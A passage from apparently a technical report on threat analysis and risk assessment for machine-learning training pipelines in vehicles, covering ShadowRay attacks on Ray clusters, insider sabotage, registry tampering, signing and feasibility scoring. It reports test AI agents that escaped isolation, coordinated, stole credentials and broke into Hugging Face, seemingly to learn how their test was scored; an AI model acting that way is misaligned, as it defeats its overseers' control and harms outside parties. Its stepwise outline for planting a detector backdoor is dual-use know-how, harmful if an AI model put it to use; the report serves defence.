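Ray is open-source software that runs a program across many machines. Anyscale, which makes Ray, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the software's users. Engineers submit jobs through Ray's dashboard. For years Ray didn't check who was submitting them, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run any command on the cluster.

Security researchers reported Ray's missing login and four other flaws in late 2023. Anyscale fixed the other four but argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing login, CVE-2023-48022, was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". It reasoned that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so a company has to keep untrusted people off the network around the cluster. Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give users a false sense of security. It accepted that others might reasonably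 disagree and promised to add a login anyway.

This position is coherent for a company that runs Ray on a closed network, but many users ran it on open ones. Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks and named them ShadowRay, pointed out that Ray's deployment guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on clusters, encouraged people to open the dashboard on every network interface. NVD's official entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, still marks the flaw as disputed.

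A TARA doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the attack path exists wherever an attacker can reach an open dashboard. But the "disputed" label makes a company less likely to notice the flaw, since many scanning tools skip disputed flaws. There was also no corrected version to install, so a manufacturer that only checked whether its software was up to date would have found nothing wrong.

Anyscale added a token login to Ray in November 2025 and announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025). The login is optional in version 2.52. According to Ray's documentation, it is on by default for single-machine clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61.

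A closed network also offers less protection than it once seemed to. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers were using another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI*. The attack starts when a developer who runs Ray opens a malicious website. The site uses the developer's browser to send commands to Ray on that computer, and can attack other Ray systems on the same network, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). Version 2.52 fixes this flaw. Manufacturers that have recorded a cybersecurity claim that nobody outside can reach the cluster have good reason to check it again.

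### What the attackers did with the clusters

According to MITRE's *ShadowRay*, the first campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and affected sectors including education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Its size is uncertain. Oligo Security wrote of thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, while Censys' *March 28, 2024* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts in a scan of the internet. Much of the gap may come from what each source counted, because a single exposed dashboard can control many machines.

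*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave of attacks, by different attackers. It counts more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but some were researchers' decoys, and the paper confirms only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

Both groups mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The second group used Ray's own scheduling to start its program on every machine in a cluster. To keep the owners from noticing, it took about 60% of the processors and hid its GPU use from the dashboard. One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. When GitLab removed the group's files, the group moved to GitHub within days.

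The attackers also had access to credentials and company data, in addition to processors. In the first campaign, Oligo Security found stolen password data and exposed keys for databases and cloud accounts. In the second, one server was connected to a drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which represented several years of a company's work.

Oligo Security warned that attackers could have infected models during training, but neither of its accounts reports an altered model. This is only moderately reassuring, because a few changed lines in a loading script are harder to detect than a cryptocurrency miner, which keeps processors busy and has to contact an outside server. Still, the attackers' behavior suggests they weren't interested in the models. More recent attacks look similar. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026)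 reports that attackers were stealing credentials through a flaw in MLflow, a program for tracking training runs. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes credential theft and mining on exposed AI systems.

### Spoiled training runs and planted backdoors

Most of the sabotage alleged at ByteDance would be very unlikely to hurt anyone on a road. The pedestrian detector, if trained with a reversed step, would get worse at finding pedestrians and fail its release test. A frozen training job would produce no detector. The manufacturer would lose weeks of work, but the impact on road users would be negligible, so the risk value is 1 even when attack feasibility is high.

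There are two exceptions. If the company was retraining the detector to correct a known failure, the delay would leave that failure in cars on the road for longer. If the detector normally scores well above the release threshold, mild sabotage could degrade it without pushing it below the threshold. Analysts should give each case its own damage scenario.

A targeted backdoor takes much more work. The attacker has to:

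1. find out which job will train the version that goes into cars
2. change how that job loads its data, so that the boxes around people with the bag disappear
3. check that the resulting detector misses those people and performs normally otherwise
4. keep the change in place for long enough, and remove it before anyone looks

The labels don't record who is carrying which bag, so for the second step the attacker needs a list of suitable images or a program that recognizes the pattern. If there are too few suitable images, the code could paste the pattern onto pedestrians during the step that resizes and varies the images.

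Once the code works, however, it applies to every matching image, unlike a lone annotator's deletions. The altered data exists only in the cluster's memory and disappears when training ends.

### Rating an outsider

The two illustrative ratings below are for attacks that begin with an exposed dashboard. The first attack ends when the attacker can run commands on the cluster, and the second continues until the detector has a working backdoor.

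| Factor | Running code on the cluster | Planting a targeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 week: 1 | Up to 6 months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 30 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

Strong evidence supports the first rating. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* describes the flaws as easy to find and exploit, and the second ShadowRay group used attack code that others had already published. The window of opportunity is unlimited because an open dashboard accepts commands at any hour.

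The backdoor has a severe impact, so its risk value is 2. Nobody has reported such an attack on a driving company, and the six months are an estimate. An outsider has to learn how the company trains its models, develop the change and wait for the right job.

The seven points for knowledge are less certain, because an attacker who is already inside may find the training code on a shared drive, as in the cluster with the 240-gigabyte archive. The six months already include the time needed to read it. Without the seven points, the sum is 23, which makes the feasibility low and the risk value 3. To keep the very low rating, the manufacturer has to store its training code and documents where a job on the cluster can't read them.

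### Rating an insider

Now suppose the attacker is an engineer on the pedestrian team who has the right to submit jobs. The illustrative rating is:

| Factor | Level and points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month: 4 | The engineer already works with the code and knows when the release run will start |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | The backdoor has to work without spoiling the ordinary test results |
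| Knowledge | Confidential: 7 | The details of training stay inside the company |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | The account works every day, but colleagues can see the jobs, and the company can revoke it |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | The company supplies the cluster |

The sum is 18, so the feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4. But the engineer learned all the confidential information on the first day of the job. If knowing it adds no points, the sum is 11, the feasibility is high and the risk value is 5.

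The difference comes from two readings of the same factor. In one, the points describe the information, so confidential information scores 7 whoever the attacker is. This reading has some logic, because secrecy limits how many people could carry out the attack. Expertise earns points for the same reason, and nobody proposes scoring it zero when the attacker is already an expert.

On the other reading, the points describe what a particular attacker still has to find out. This fits the purpose of attack potential better, since the scale is supposed to measure effort, and the engineer makes no effort to learn what they already know. Analysts already adjust the window of opportunity for the attacker's access, so that a car's owner can score 0 and a stranger 10, and it would be odd not to adjust for knowledge as well. Giving the engineer zero for expertise too would lower the sum to 5, and the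 feasibility would still be high.

For an insider, then, 11 is the better score, because 18 includes points for information the attacker already has. Those points should be added back only for information that the company keeps from that person. For example, an engineer on the lane detection team might be able to submit jobs without knowing how the pedestrian team loads its images. If the pedestrian team's code were closed to that engineer, the 7 points would apply. If all 60 people can read all the code, the points should not apply to any of them.

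The same rule barely affects the labeling environment. An annotator who works alone already knows the labeling rules, so the sum falls from 11 to 8 and the feasibility stays high. With double labeling and random assignment, the annotator still has to find out how the contractor assigns images, so the 7 points remain.

One objection is that almost every insider path will now get a high rating, and managers will stop paying attention. The points also don't measure how likely an employee is to turn against the company, and most employees never will. But the ByteDance case began with a grievance about computing time, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume that an insider needs an extraordinary motive. Analysts can make a high rating more useful by recording how many people could use the path, because a path open to four people calls for different measures from one open to 60, even if both score 11.

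### Separated duties, reviewed code and repeated runs

A dashboard login helps against outsiders but does almost nothing about insiders, who need to log in. Ray's login is a single token that everyone on the cluster shares and that never expires, so Ray can't use it to distinguish an engineer from an intern, or a trial run from the run that produces the release.

The manufacturer therefore has to separate duties by other means. Engineers can experiment freely on one cluster, while an automated account runs release training on another, where engineers can't submit jobs or change files. The people who administer the release cluster shouldn't also write training code. According to 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), Tian said that the other intern had administrator rights and could stop colleagues' jobs openly. If so, the team gave an intern far more power over other people's work than training a model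 requires.

A second engineer should review and approve every change to the training code, including settings and the scripts that load images. The release cluster should run only the approved version. Libraries and pretrained models need the same control, or an attacker will alter those instead. For each release, the cluster can build a fresh environment from a list of approved files and start the run only if every file's fingerprint matches. That check would have caught the altered copy of T5 and the replaced PyTorch files that Tian's colleagues describe.

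Starting from the insider's 11 points, these controls change the illustrative rating as follows:

| Control | Change in points | New sum | Feasibility and risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate release cluster | Window from easy to difficult: +9 | 20 | Low, 3 |
| Review of code and libraries | Time from 1 month to 6 months, to hide the change from reviewers: +13 | 24 | Low, 3 |
| Both | +22 | 33 | Very low, 2 |

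The 13 points for review are too high if the second engineer approves changes without reading them. The manufacturer could test this by occasionally submitting a harmless but wrong change and seeing whether anyone objects.

Repeating a training run can reveal tampering that other controls missed. The company records the code, data, settings and starting numbers of a release run, repeats the run on separate machines under different administrators, and compares the resulting parameters. If they differ, something outside the record affected one of the runs. The repeat won't reveal a malicious change in the approved code, because both runs would include it.

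Two training runs are hard to match exactly because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding. The developers have to choose settings that force a fixed order, which slows training. A backdoor hardly changes accuracy, so comparing only the accuracy of the two detectors would be easier but could miss it.

A full repeat also doubles the computation needed for a release. To reduce this, the company can save the parameters at regular points and repeat only some of the stretches between them. If it repeats 10 of 200 stretches at random, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing tampering that affects half of the stretches, but about a 59% chance of missing tampering limited to the last 10. The company should therefore always repeat the final stretches, where an attacker has the best chance of planting a backdoor that later training won't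 weaken.

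## Model registries: tampered files and release to vehicles

Once training ends, the pedestrian detector is a file, and an attacker who can replace that file does not need to tamper with the recordings, labels or training code. In the running example, someone with write access to the model registry replaces the finished detector with a copy that contains the backdoor. The attacker can prepare the copy on their own computers, starting from the original, so the manufacturer's data and training logs contain no trace of the attack.

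### From the registry to the car

Suppose the release cluster writes each finished detector to the registry with a version number and test results. A release manager approves one version. A conversion program adapts it to the chip in the car, the company signs the converted file, and an update server sends it out. The car installs the file only if the signature is valid.

Conversion is easy to overlook. Training commonly uses 32-bit numbers, but many vehicle chips run faster on 8-bit whole numbers. The program therefore divides each parameter w by a step size s and rounds the result:

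q = round(w / s)

The chip then calculates with s × q. If the step size is 0.01, a parameter of 0.437 is stored as 44, and the chip uses 0.44. Most parameters shift slightly, and the converted file has a different fingerprint from the file the release manager approved. A signature on the original file doesn't cover the converted one, so whoever controls the conversion program can substitute another detector. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly warns that the tools for optimizing and deploying models offer many opportunities for compromise.

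The manufacturer can run the conversion on two machines with different administrators and compare the fingerprints. This takes far less computation than repeating a training run. The manufacturer should also repeat the release tests on the converted file, because the cars will use that file.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion at a company that stores models took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the agents in the test (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

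The evaluator METR investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored, not to corrupt anyone's model.

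Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company had verified that its published software packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) were clean, but for public models and datasets it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Its later timeline, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

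The finding that no stored model changed rests mostly on Hugging Face's own account, and nobody independent has confirmed it. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. The finding is probably right, because the agents under investigation had no apparent reason to alter a model, and an altered copy of a popular model would differ from the copies that many users already had.

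The agents could have changed some files. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials and confirmed that the accounts had write access. They put data they had taken into public dataset repositories. They also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed without being merged or released.

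The closest parallel to the running example happened at OpenAI, where the agents made the name of a trusted container image in the internal package store point to content they had supplied. OpenAI found no evidence that any program fetched that content. A registry has the same weakness if the release process requests "the approved detector" by name, because the process will accept whatever is stored under that name. Requesting the file by its fingerprint instead would make the process reject a substitute. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends tying all records about a model to its fingerprint for this reason.

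The break-in also matters to a manufacturer that built its detector from a pretrained network on Hugging Face. If the company recorded the file's hash at the first download, it can check every later download against it and doesn't have to rely on the platform's investigation.

### Model files that run code, and a default password

Some model files can run malicious code when opened. Files in pickle, an older format for storing Python objects, contain instructions for rebuilding the model, and those instructions can run any program the file's author chooses. If the pedestrian team downloads a malicious pickle file as its starting network, loading it runs the hidden program on the training cluster with the permissions of whoever loaded it, which may include writing to the registry.

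Pickle-based model files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 Pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). Some came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a company can't avoid the format just by choosing well-known publishers.

Existing defenses can flag or block harmless models. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and staff who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. PickleBall, a restricted loader, refuses any instruction that isn't on an approved list. In its own evaluation, it failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family. This matters for the running example because YOLO models are object detectors, and a team that builds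 on one might turn the loader off to get its work done.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines what a file's instructions do in context instead of judging them by name. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The results are very good, but the team assembled the test itself, and attackers haven't yet had time to adapt to the scanner.

A simpler solution is a file format that can't contain instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) says that Safetensors prevents code execution entirely, but that developers have been slow to adopt safer loading options because they worry about compatibility. The manufacturer can convert each outside model once, on an isolated machine,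 and allow only Safetensors files into its registry. This doesn't stop the attack in the running example, because a backdoored detector consists of ordinary numbers, which Safetensors can also store.

The registry software can also have flaws. MLflow, which attackers have already used to steal cloud credentials, includes a model registry. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a default password in a settings file. An outsider who used it could run code as the administrator without stealing a token. *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. A researcher reported it in October 2025, the advisory came out in February 2026, and an October 2026 update names 3.16.1 as the corrected version.

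### Rating the replacement of a model file

Both ratings below are illustrative. In the first, an outsider has stolen a token with write access to the registry, and nothing later in the process checks where a file came from. In the second, the conversion program and the car both verify signatures, and the signing key is in a hardware module that signs files without exposing the key.

| Factor | Stolen write token, no signatures | Verified signatures and a protected key |
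|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 6 months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge | Confidential: 7 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 |
| Sum | 18 | 50 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low |
| Risk value, with severe impact | 4 | 2 |

Most of the points in the first column are for preparing the replacement. The attacker must add a backdoor without reducing the detector's ordinary accuracy, and must know which version will go into cars and what checks follow. The token adds very few points, so the default password in MLflow would barely change the total.

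The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, which is a reason to doubt the first column. If an attacker with similar agents could do all the work within a day, elapsed time would score 0 and the sum would be 14, the lowest medium score. If the agents also supplied most of the skill, so that the attacker only had to be proficient, the sum would be 11 and the feasibility high. A score of 18 is still reasonable because no one has shown agents planting a working backdoor in a driving model, but the manufacturer shouldn't rely on it for long.

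An insider is already a greater risk. An engineer who has write access to the registry and knows the release process gets no points for knowledge, which also makes the sum 11 and the risk value 5. With signatures and a protected key, the same engineer's attack scores 39, so its feasibility is very low.

That second score assumes that no single person can get a file signed. If the hardware module signs any file the engineer sends, the engineer can get a tampered file signed without stealing the key. The signing service should accept only files whose fingerprints match a conversion of the approved model, and two people should have to authorize each release. The company also has to verify the model before conversion, because if only the car checks signatures, an attacker can replace the file earlier and the company will sign the replacement.

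Some systems use one secret key both to create and to check the proof that a file is genuine. *Modelstamp* (2026) shows that anyone who holds such a key can approve replacement content. Cars must check files, so in these systems every car would contain the key an attacker needs to forge them. Public-key signatures avoid this because the car holds only the public key, which can't create signatures.

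### What a signature leaves open

To sign a model, the company computes the file's fingerprint and combines it with a private key. The car computes the fingerprint again and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key released this exact file. According to its own description, the open-source program *model-signing 1.1.1* lets users check that a model comes from a known or trusted identity and that nobody has tampered with it after training.

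A fingerprint cannot reveal tampering that happened before it was computed. If an annotator deletes bounding boxes to plant a backdoor and the detector is trained on those labels, the backdoor is already in the model when the company computes its fingerprint. The company then unknowingly signs the backdoored file, and every car accepts it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* also notes that checks of the model alone may not detect data poisoning.

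Signing is still worth doing, and it has become much easier. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalog since March 2025. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training system request a certificate tied to the identity of the developer or training job and valid just long enough to sign one model. This suits the transfer from the cluster to the registry because there is no permanent key to steal. For vehicles, a long-lived key in a hardware module is more practical, because a car may have to check an update offline, years after it was built.

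Signatures also don't expire by themselves. *Modelstamp* points out that an attacker can reuse old evidence that is still valid. In the running example, the attacker could send cars an earlier detector that has a known failure but was properly signed by the manufacturer. Cars should therefore reject any detector with a lower version number than the one installed.

### Combining the four places

The threat scenario takes the rating of its easiest path. In the illustrative ratings for the pedestrian detector, that path is the annotator who deletes boxes. The annotator scores 8 when knowledge they already have earns no points. The table adds controls one row at a time:

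| Controls added | Easiest remaining path and its sum | Combined risk value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Annotator acting alone: 8 | 5 |
| Signatures and a protected key | Annotator acting alone: 8 | 5 |
| Double labeling, random assignment and fingerprints for labels | Engineer who changes the training code: 11 | 5 |
| Separate release cluster and reviewed code | Compromised labeling model: 14 | 4 |
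| Signed recordings, and a labeling model that the manufacturer adapts on its own closed machines | Altered files in ingest storage: 22 | 3 |

Signing alone leaves the combined risk at 5 because the labeling path determines it. Fixing labeling lowers the risk to 4 if points are given for the engineer's existing knowledge, which would raise the engineer's score from 11 to 18. With the score of 11 used here, the manufacturer also has to fix the training cluster to reach 4.

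In the last row, moving the labeling model's adaptation to closed machines changes the window of opportunity from easy to difficult, which adds 9 points and raises the sum from 14 to 23.

Signing is still necessary, even though it doesn't change the risk value. Without signatures, an engineer could replace the file in the registry. That attack has a score of 11 and would keep the combined risk at 5 however well the company protected everything else.

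### Finding every model trained on bad data

Suppose that in June the contractor's logs show that an annotator deleted bounding boxes in a batch of images from March. The manufacturer has to find out which detectors were trained on that batch and which cars have them. It can do this only if it recorded what went into each model when the model was trained.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists what to record for a training run. The list includes the identity, version and fingerprint of each dataset and how the run sampled from it, the training code and settings, the versions of important libraries, the random seeds, and the fingerprint of the resulting model. The company signs the record and ties it to that last fingerprint, so nobody can attach it to a different file. For the detector, the manufacturer should also record which network the training started from and which model proposed the labels.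 In an invented example, the records might show:

| Model | Training data | Started from | Affected by the March batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 3.0 | Dataset 6, from before March | Public network | No |
| Detector 3.1 | Dataset 7, including the batch | Public network | Yes, directly |
| Labeling model 5 | Dataset 7, including the batch | Public network | Yes, directly |
| Detector 3.2 | Dataset 8, without the batch | Detector 3.1 | Possibly, through its starting parameters |
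| Detector 4.0 | Dataset 9, without the batch, with boxes proposed by labeling model 5 | Public network | Possibly, through its labels |

A search for the March batch finds only detector 3.1 and the labeling model. To find the other two affected models, the manufacturer has to search for everything that used an affected model, and repeat this until no new models turn up. The indirect cases are worth the effort because backdoors can carry over to later models. Gu and colleagues found that their trigger still reduced accuracy after retraining on clean Swedish signs, and Lee and colleagues found that a backdoor with a common pattern passed from a teacher model to its students almost every time.

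Someone still has to test the suspects that the search identifies. In this case the company knows which boxes are missing, so it can look for what the people in those images have in common and test each detector on that. If it finds the bag, it will want to return the cars to detector 3.0, but the cars will reject it because its version number is lower than that of the detector they have. The manufacturer can sign the old parameters again under a new number, such as 4.1, after checking that 3.0 doesn't bring back some other known failure.

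Companies will mostly have to build these records themselves. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signature format NVIDIA uses, says training data sources have yet to be added to the format. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* says there is no efficient way yet to bind proof about training data to the resulting model. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes a chain of signed claims about a model's origin and later changes, partly so users can react more easily when a supplier turns out to be compromised. A signed record can still contain false information if an attacker controlled the training system that wrote it, so the records need the same separation of duties as the release cluster.

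### When retraining should reopen the TARA

Two clauses of ISO/SAE 21434 apply after the first analysis. Clause 8 covers continual activities, such as monitoring for new security information and analyzing vulnerabilities, and clause 13 covers incident response and updates. Neither gives much guidance on a model that changes every month. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard isn't explicit about how to update a TARA and mentions only in a side note that threat scenarios can be updated. UN Regulation 155, by contrast, requires a process that keeps the risk assessment current.

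Grimm and colleagues want every software update to feed into the TARA. *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers* (Song, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also argues for repeating the analysis throughout development, because details such as the choice of libraries are not known at the start. But if the manufacturer retrains the detector monthly, twelve full analyses a year would soon become a formality.

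The training records offer a cheaper way to decide. The analysts compare the record of the new run with that of the last run the TARA covered. If only the images and labels are new, and they came from the same fleet and contractor under the same controls, it is enough to confirm that the cybersecurity claims still hold. The analysts should reopen the affected attack paths if:

- the recordings come from a new source, or a different contractor or model labeled them
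- the run used a new library or pretrained network, or the conversion program has changed
- more people or programs can now write to the labels, the training code or the registry
- a new incident or published attack contradicts one of the ratings

The last condition doesn't depend on retraining. For example, if someone published a method that needed only a few dozen staged images, the low rating for bags on collection routes would be out of date that day, even if the next training run were months away.

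Incidents during development are easy to miss because the standard defines a cybersecurity incident as a situation "in the field". Grimm and colleagues note that this leaves out development if the phrase refers only to vehicles in operation. On that reading, a break-in at the registry before the first release wouldn't count. They propose a definition that includes violations of the organization's own security policy. Until the standard changes, the manufacturer can use clause 8, under which any security information relevant to the item counts as a cybersecurity event. Hugging Face's statement of July 16 would have been such an event for any company whose detector started from a network stored there.

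The next step depends on whether the TARA already contains a matching attack path. If it does, the analysts update the feasibility rating, for instance by reducing the estimated time needed to replace a model file. If it does not, Grimm and colleagues conclude that the original analysis overlooked a threat. The analysts then have to add the path and check whether any detector already in cars could have been affected.

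## Published feasibility ratings for poisoning, and why they differ

Without extra controls, the illustrative ratings for poisoning the pedestrian detector range from 8 points (high feasibility) for an annotator who deletes bounding boxes to 30 points (very low feasibility) for an attacker who leaves bags along data collection routes. These ratings are hard to check against published work because few researchers have rated poisoning under ISO/SAE 21434, and those who have often don't make clear what access the attacker starts with.

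### What "easy injection" assumes

In the joint safety and security analysis mentioned earlier, Pavlitska and colleagues rate nine threat scenarios for a camera perception system. They rate only one as highly feasible, in which an attacker uploads manipulated images into the training data so that the network misbehaves in certain situations. Their reason is "easy injection". They give a medium feasibility rating to a sticker that makes the network mistake a vehicle for an empty road, because the attacker has to come physically close.

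These ratings imply that poisoning a training set is easier than putting a sticker on a car, which is true for some attackers. If the training set includes a public collection that accepts contributions from anyone, an expert could prepare and upload images within a month, using public information and standard equipment. This scores 10 on the Annex G scale, which means high feasibility. If the manufacturer uses only its own recordings, the attacker has to get into ingest storage, which scored 18, or medium. An attacker with access only to the roadside scored 30.

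The word "uploads" suggests the public collection, but Pavlitska and colleagues don't name the dataset, the attacker or the route. The omission probably follows from how they chose their assets. They list six, including the model update and training pipeline, but set the pipeline aside because the limitations of neural networks don't directly affect it. They later treat poisoning as a threat to the network's behavior, but with the pipeline excluded, their analysis contains no storage, accounts or contractors for an attacker to get past.

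"Easy injection" may also describe only one step of the attack. An attacker might get a file into a dataset in minutes but could need months to make one that survives labeling and trains the detector to miss a bag.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the levels by their own judgment, without incident data or a check by several experts. Their rating gives a manufacturer good reason to find out who can add to its training data, but it isn't an estimate of how hard poisoning would be at a particular company.

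### Effort measured on a traffic-sign classifier

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to measure an attacker's effort instead of judging it. They trained a small network to classify German traffic signs in 30-by-30-pixel images, then attacked it with a clean-label backdoor from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public collection of ready-made attacks. The attack altered 50% of the training images and ran on a desktop computer with an ordinary gaming graphics card.

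| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack steps | 21: 10 for what the attacker must know, 6 for reaching the goal, 5 for choosing the wrong label |
| Time, including training | 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes |
| Computing resources | 9% of the processor and 8.1 GB of graphics memory |
| Accuracy | Down from 0.94 to 0.06 |

A step here is a subgoal, such as choosing a trigger or training a substitute classifier to practice on. Schröder and Breier chose not to combine steps, time and computing resources into one effort score. The three are measured in different units (a count, seconds and megabytes), and Schröder and Breier had no comparable measurements of other attacks to use in setting relative weights.

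Their reasoning also counts against the attack-potential scale, whose five factors have no common unit either. The example values imply that needing six months instead of one (13 points) hinders an attacker more than needing strictly confidential instead of public information (11 points). That may be right, but an analyst would need measurements of many attacks to know.

The 8.1 GB reported in the paper is nearly all the memory on the card used, and machine learning software often reserves a whole card whether it needs it or not, so a smaller card might have been enough. The paper also reports a damage score of 4.62, described as the sum of four inverted performance metrics. However, the metrics in its table add up to 3.89, and four numbers between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4.

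The larger problem is that the attack wasn't designed to avoid detection. Poisoning 50% of a million-image training set would mean altering 500,000 files, whereas Han and colleagues needed to alter only 0.55% of their lane images. A sign classifier with 6% accuracy would also fail any release test. But the 6% may apply only to images with the trigger, since Schröder and Breier say that every image with a backdoor gets a different label. In that case the important number is the accuracy on ordinary signs after the attack, which they don't report.

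This experiment didn't include all the work that a hidden attack needs. The attacker has to find the smallest dose of poisoned data that works, keep accuracy on ordinary inputs normal and make the trigger work outdoors. The attacker also has to get access to the training set, which Schröder and Breier already had. They used a network with no countermeasures because they wanted to find the greatest damage for the least effort.

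The experiment shows that computation is not an obstacle. An attacker who already controls the training data and has the toolbox needs less than a day, some proficiency and standard equipment. These requirements score 3 points, so the feasibility is high. This rating agrees with "easy injection", as long as the attacker can already write to the training set.

### Surveys that leave poisoning out

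Few ratings have been published because there has been little research. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews more than 170 papers and assesses how exposed vehicles are to each attack and how severe it would be. It calls for more realistic security evaluations and lists attacks during training among the areas that need more study.

The survey *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rates more than 30 published attacks on vehicle cameras under ISO/SAE 21434. It sorts them into eight classes, such as stickers, projected images and blinding lights, but none of the classes is poisoning.

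Their closest match is the image-scaling technique that Han and colleagues used to hide cones from reviewers. Kühr and colleagues give it medium feasibility, the same as the illustrative rating for altering files in ingest storage. However, their rating is for a different attack, in which someone manipulates images inside a moving car, sometimes after compromising other software there, so it does not support the illustrative rating.

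### One attack with all four ratings

The attack-potential scale can produce different results even when analysts describe exactly the same system. Breier and Hou demonstrate this with an attack on a vehicle's electronics. An electromagnetic pulse disturbs a chip just as it checks the signature on its software, and the chip accepts software it should have rejected. The attack always takes an expert (6 points), public information (0) and specialized equipment (4). Only the time and the window of opportunity change:

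| Attacker | Elapsed time | Window of opportunity | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with unlimited access | Up to 6 months: 17 | Unlimited: 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower, a stranger to the car | Up to 1 week: 1 | Difficult: 10 | 21 | Low |
| Follower, in a workshop | Up to 1 week: 1 | Moderate: 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower, the car's owner | Up to 1 week: 1 | Unlimited: 0 | 11 | High |

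A follower is an attacker who repeats a published attack. The chip is the same in every row. Publication alone removes 16 points, which is more than the combined width of the medium and low bands (11 points).

The simpler approaches in Annex G avoid this problem because they use few of the facts. Breier and Hou show that the attack-vector and CVSS approaches rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the chip is. For a training pipeline, the attack-vector approach errs by rating feasibility too high. It would rate changing a label over the internet as high, no matter how carefully the contractor checked its annotators' work.

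Breier and Hou exclude supply-chain manipulation from their method, so they do not rate poisoning. As an illustration, the table below extends their argument to altered files in ingest storage. The insider is a data engineer who can write to the storage and already knows how the company prepares its images.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
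|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who has to invent the method | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31 | Very low | 2 |
| Insider who has to invent the method | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Outsider who adapts published experiments | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Outsider with a complete recipe | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 12 | High | 5 |
| Insider with a complete recipe | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | 5 |

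The earlier rating assumes an outsider who adapts published experiments. A complete recipe would be a public program that makes suitable images for common pedestrian detectors and resizing methods. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox already does something similar for image classifiers, so Schröder and Breier's 17 minutes measure the effort of following an existing method rather than inventing one.

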